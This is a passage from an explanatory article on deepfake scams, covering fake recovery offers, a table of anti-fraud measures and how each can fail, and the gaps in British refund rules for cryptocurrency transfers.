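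Paying can seem worth the risk even to someone who doubts the offer, because the fee is small compared with the loss, as it is with the fee to release a fake balance. The money was also the victim's to begin with, so the offer doesn't sound too good to be true the way a foreign prince's fortune does.

Scammers who offer to help victims are more believable because some banks do refund losses and the FBI does phone people who haven't asked for help. Scammers can copy the FBI's approach, and at least one has already used a deepfake of one of its senior leaders. Victims can protect themselves by ending the call, finding the agency's number independently and refusing to pay anyone who promises to recover their money for an upfront fee. None of these steps requires them to judge whether the face or voice is real.

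### Which measures depend on spotting a fake?

Most protective measures require somebody to notice something, but often it isn't the video.

| Measure | What somebody has to notice | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing deepfake advertisements | The video or offer is fake | Scammers post new copies faster than platforms remove them |
| AI labels | The video is AI-generated | The fake carries no reliable mark, or viewers believe it anyway |
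| Advertiser licence checks | The advertiser has no licence | The scammer uses a genuine advertiser's account or sells something else |
| Calling back or asking for a code word | Someone is asking for money | The victim can't reach the relative or has only met the person online |
| Payment holds | The payment or receiving account is unusual | The payment looks normal, or the victim insists |
| Refunds | The money went to a scammer | The victim reports too late or paid in a way the rules don't cover |
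| Freezing transfers | A recent payment was fraudulent | The money has already gone |

Better deepfakes directly weaken only the measures in the first two rows of the table. A bank can stop a transfer to a suspicious account whether the victim saw a crude picture, a perfect live face swap or no face at all. A refund can help someone who still thinks the video looked real.

Britain's refund rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. This gap matters particularly for AI-linked investment fraud, since most AI-linked losses in the United States involve cryptocurrency. A scammer can ask the victim to open an account with a genuine exchange, move their savings there and then send the cryptocurrency on. The bank sees a customer paying into their own account, and the refund rules don't cover the later transfer to the scammer.
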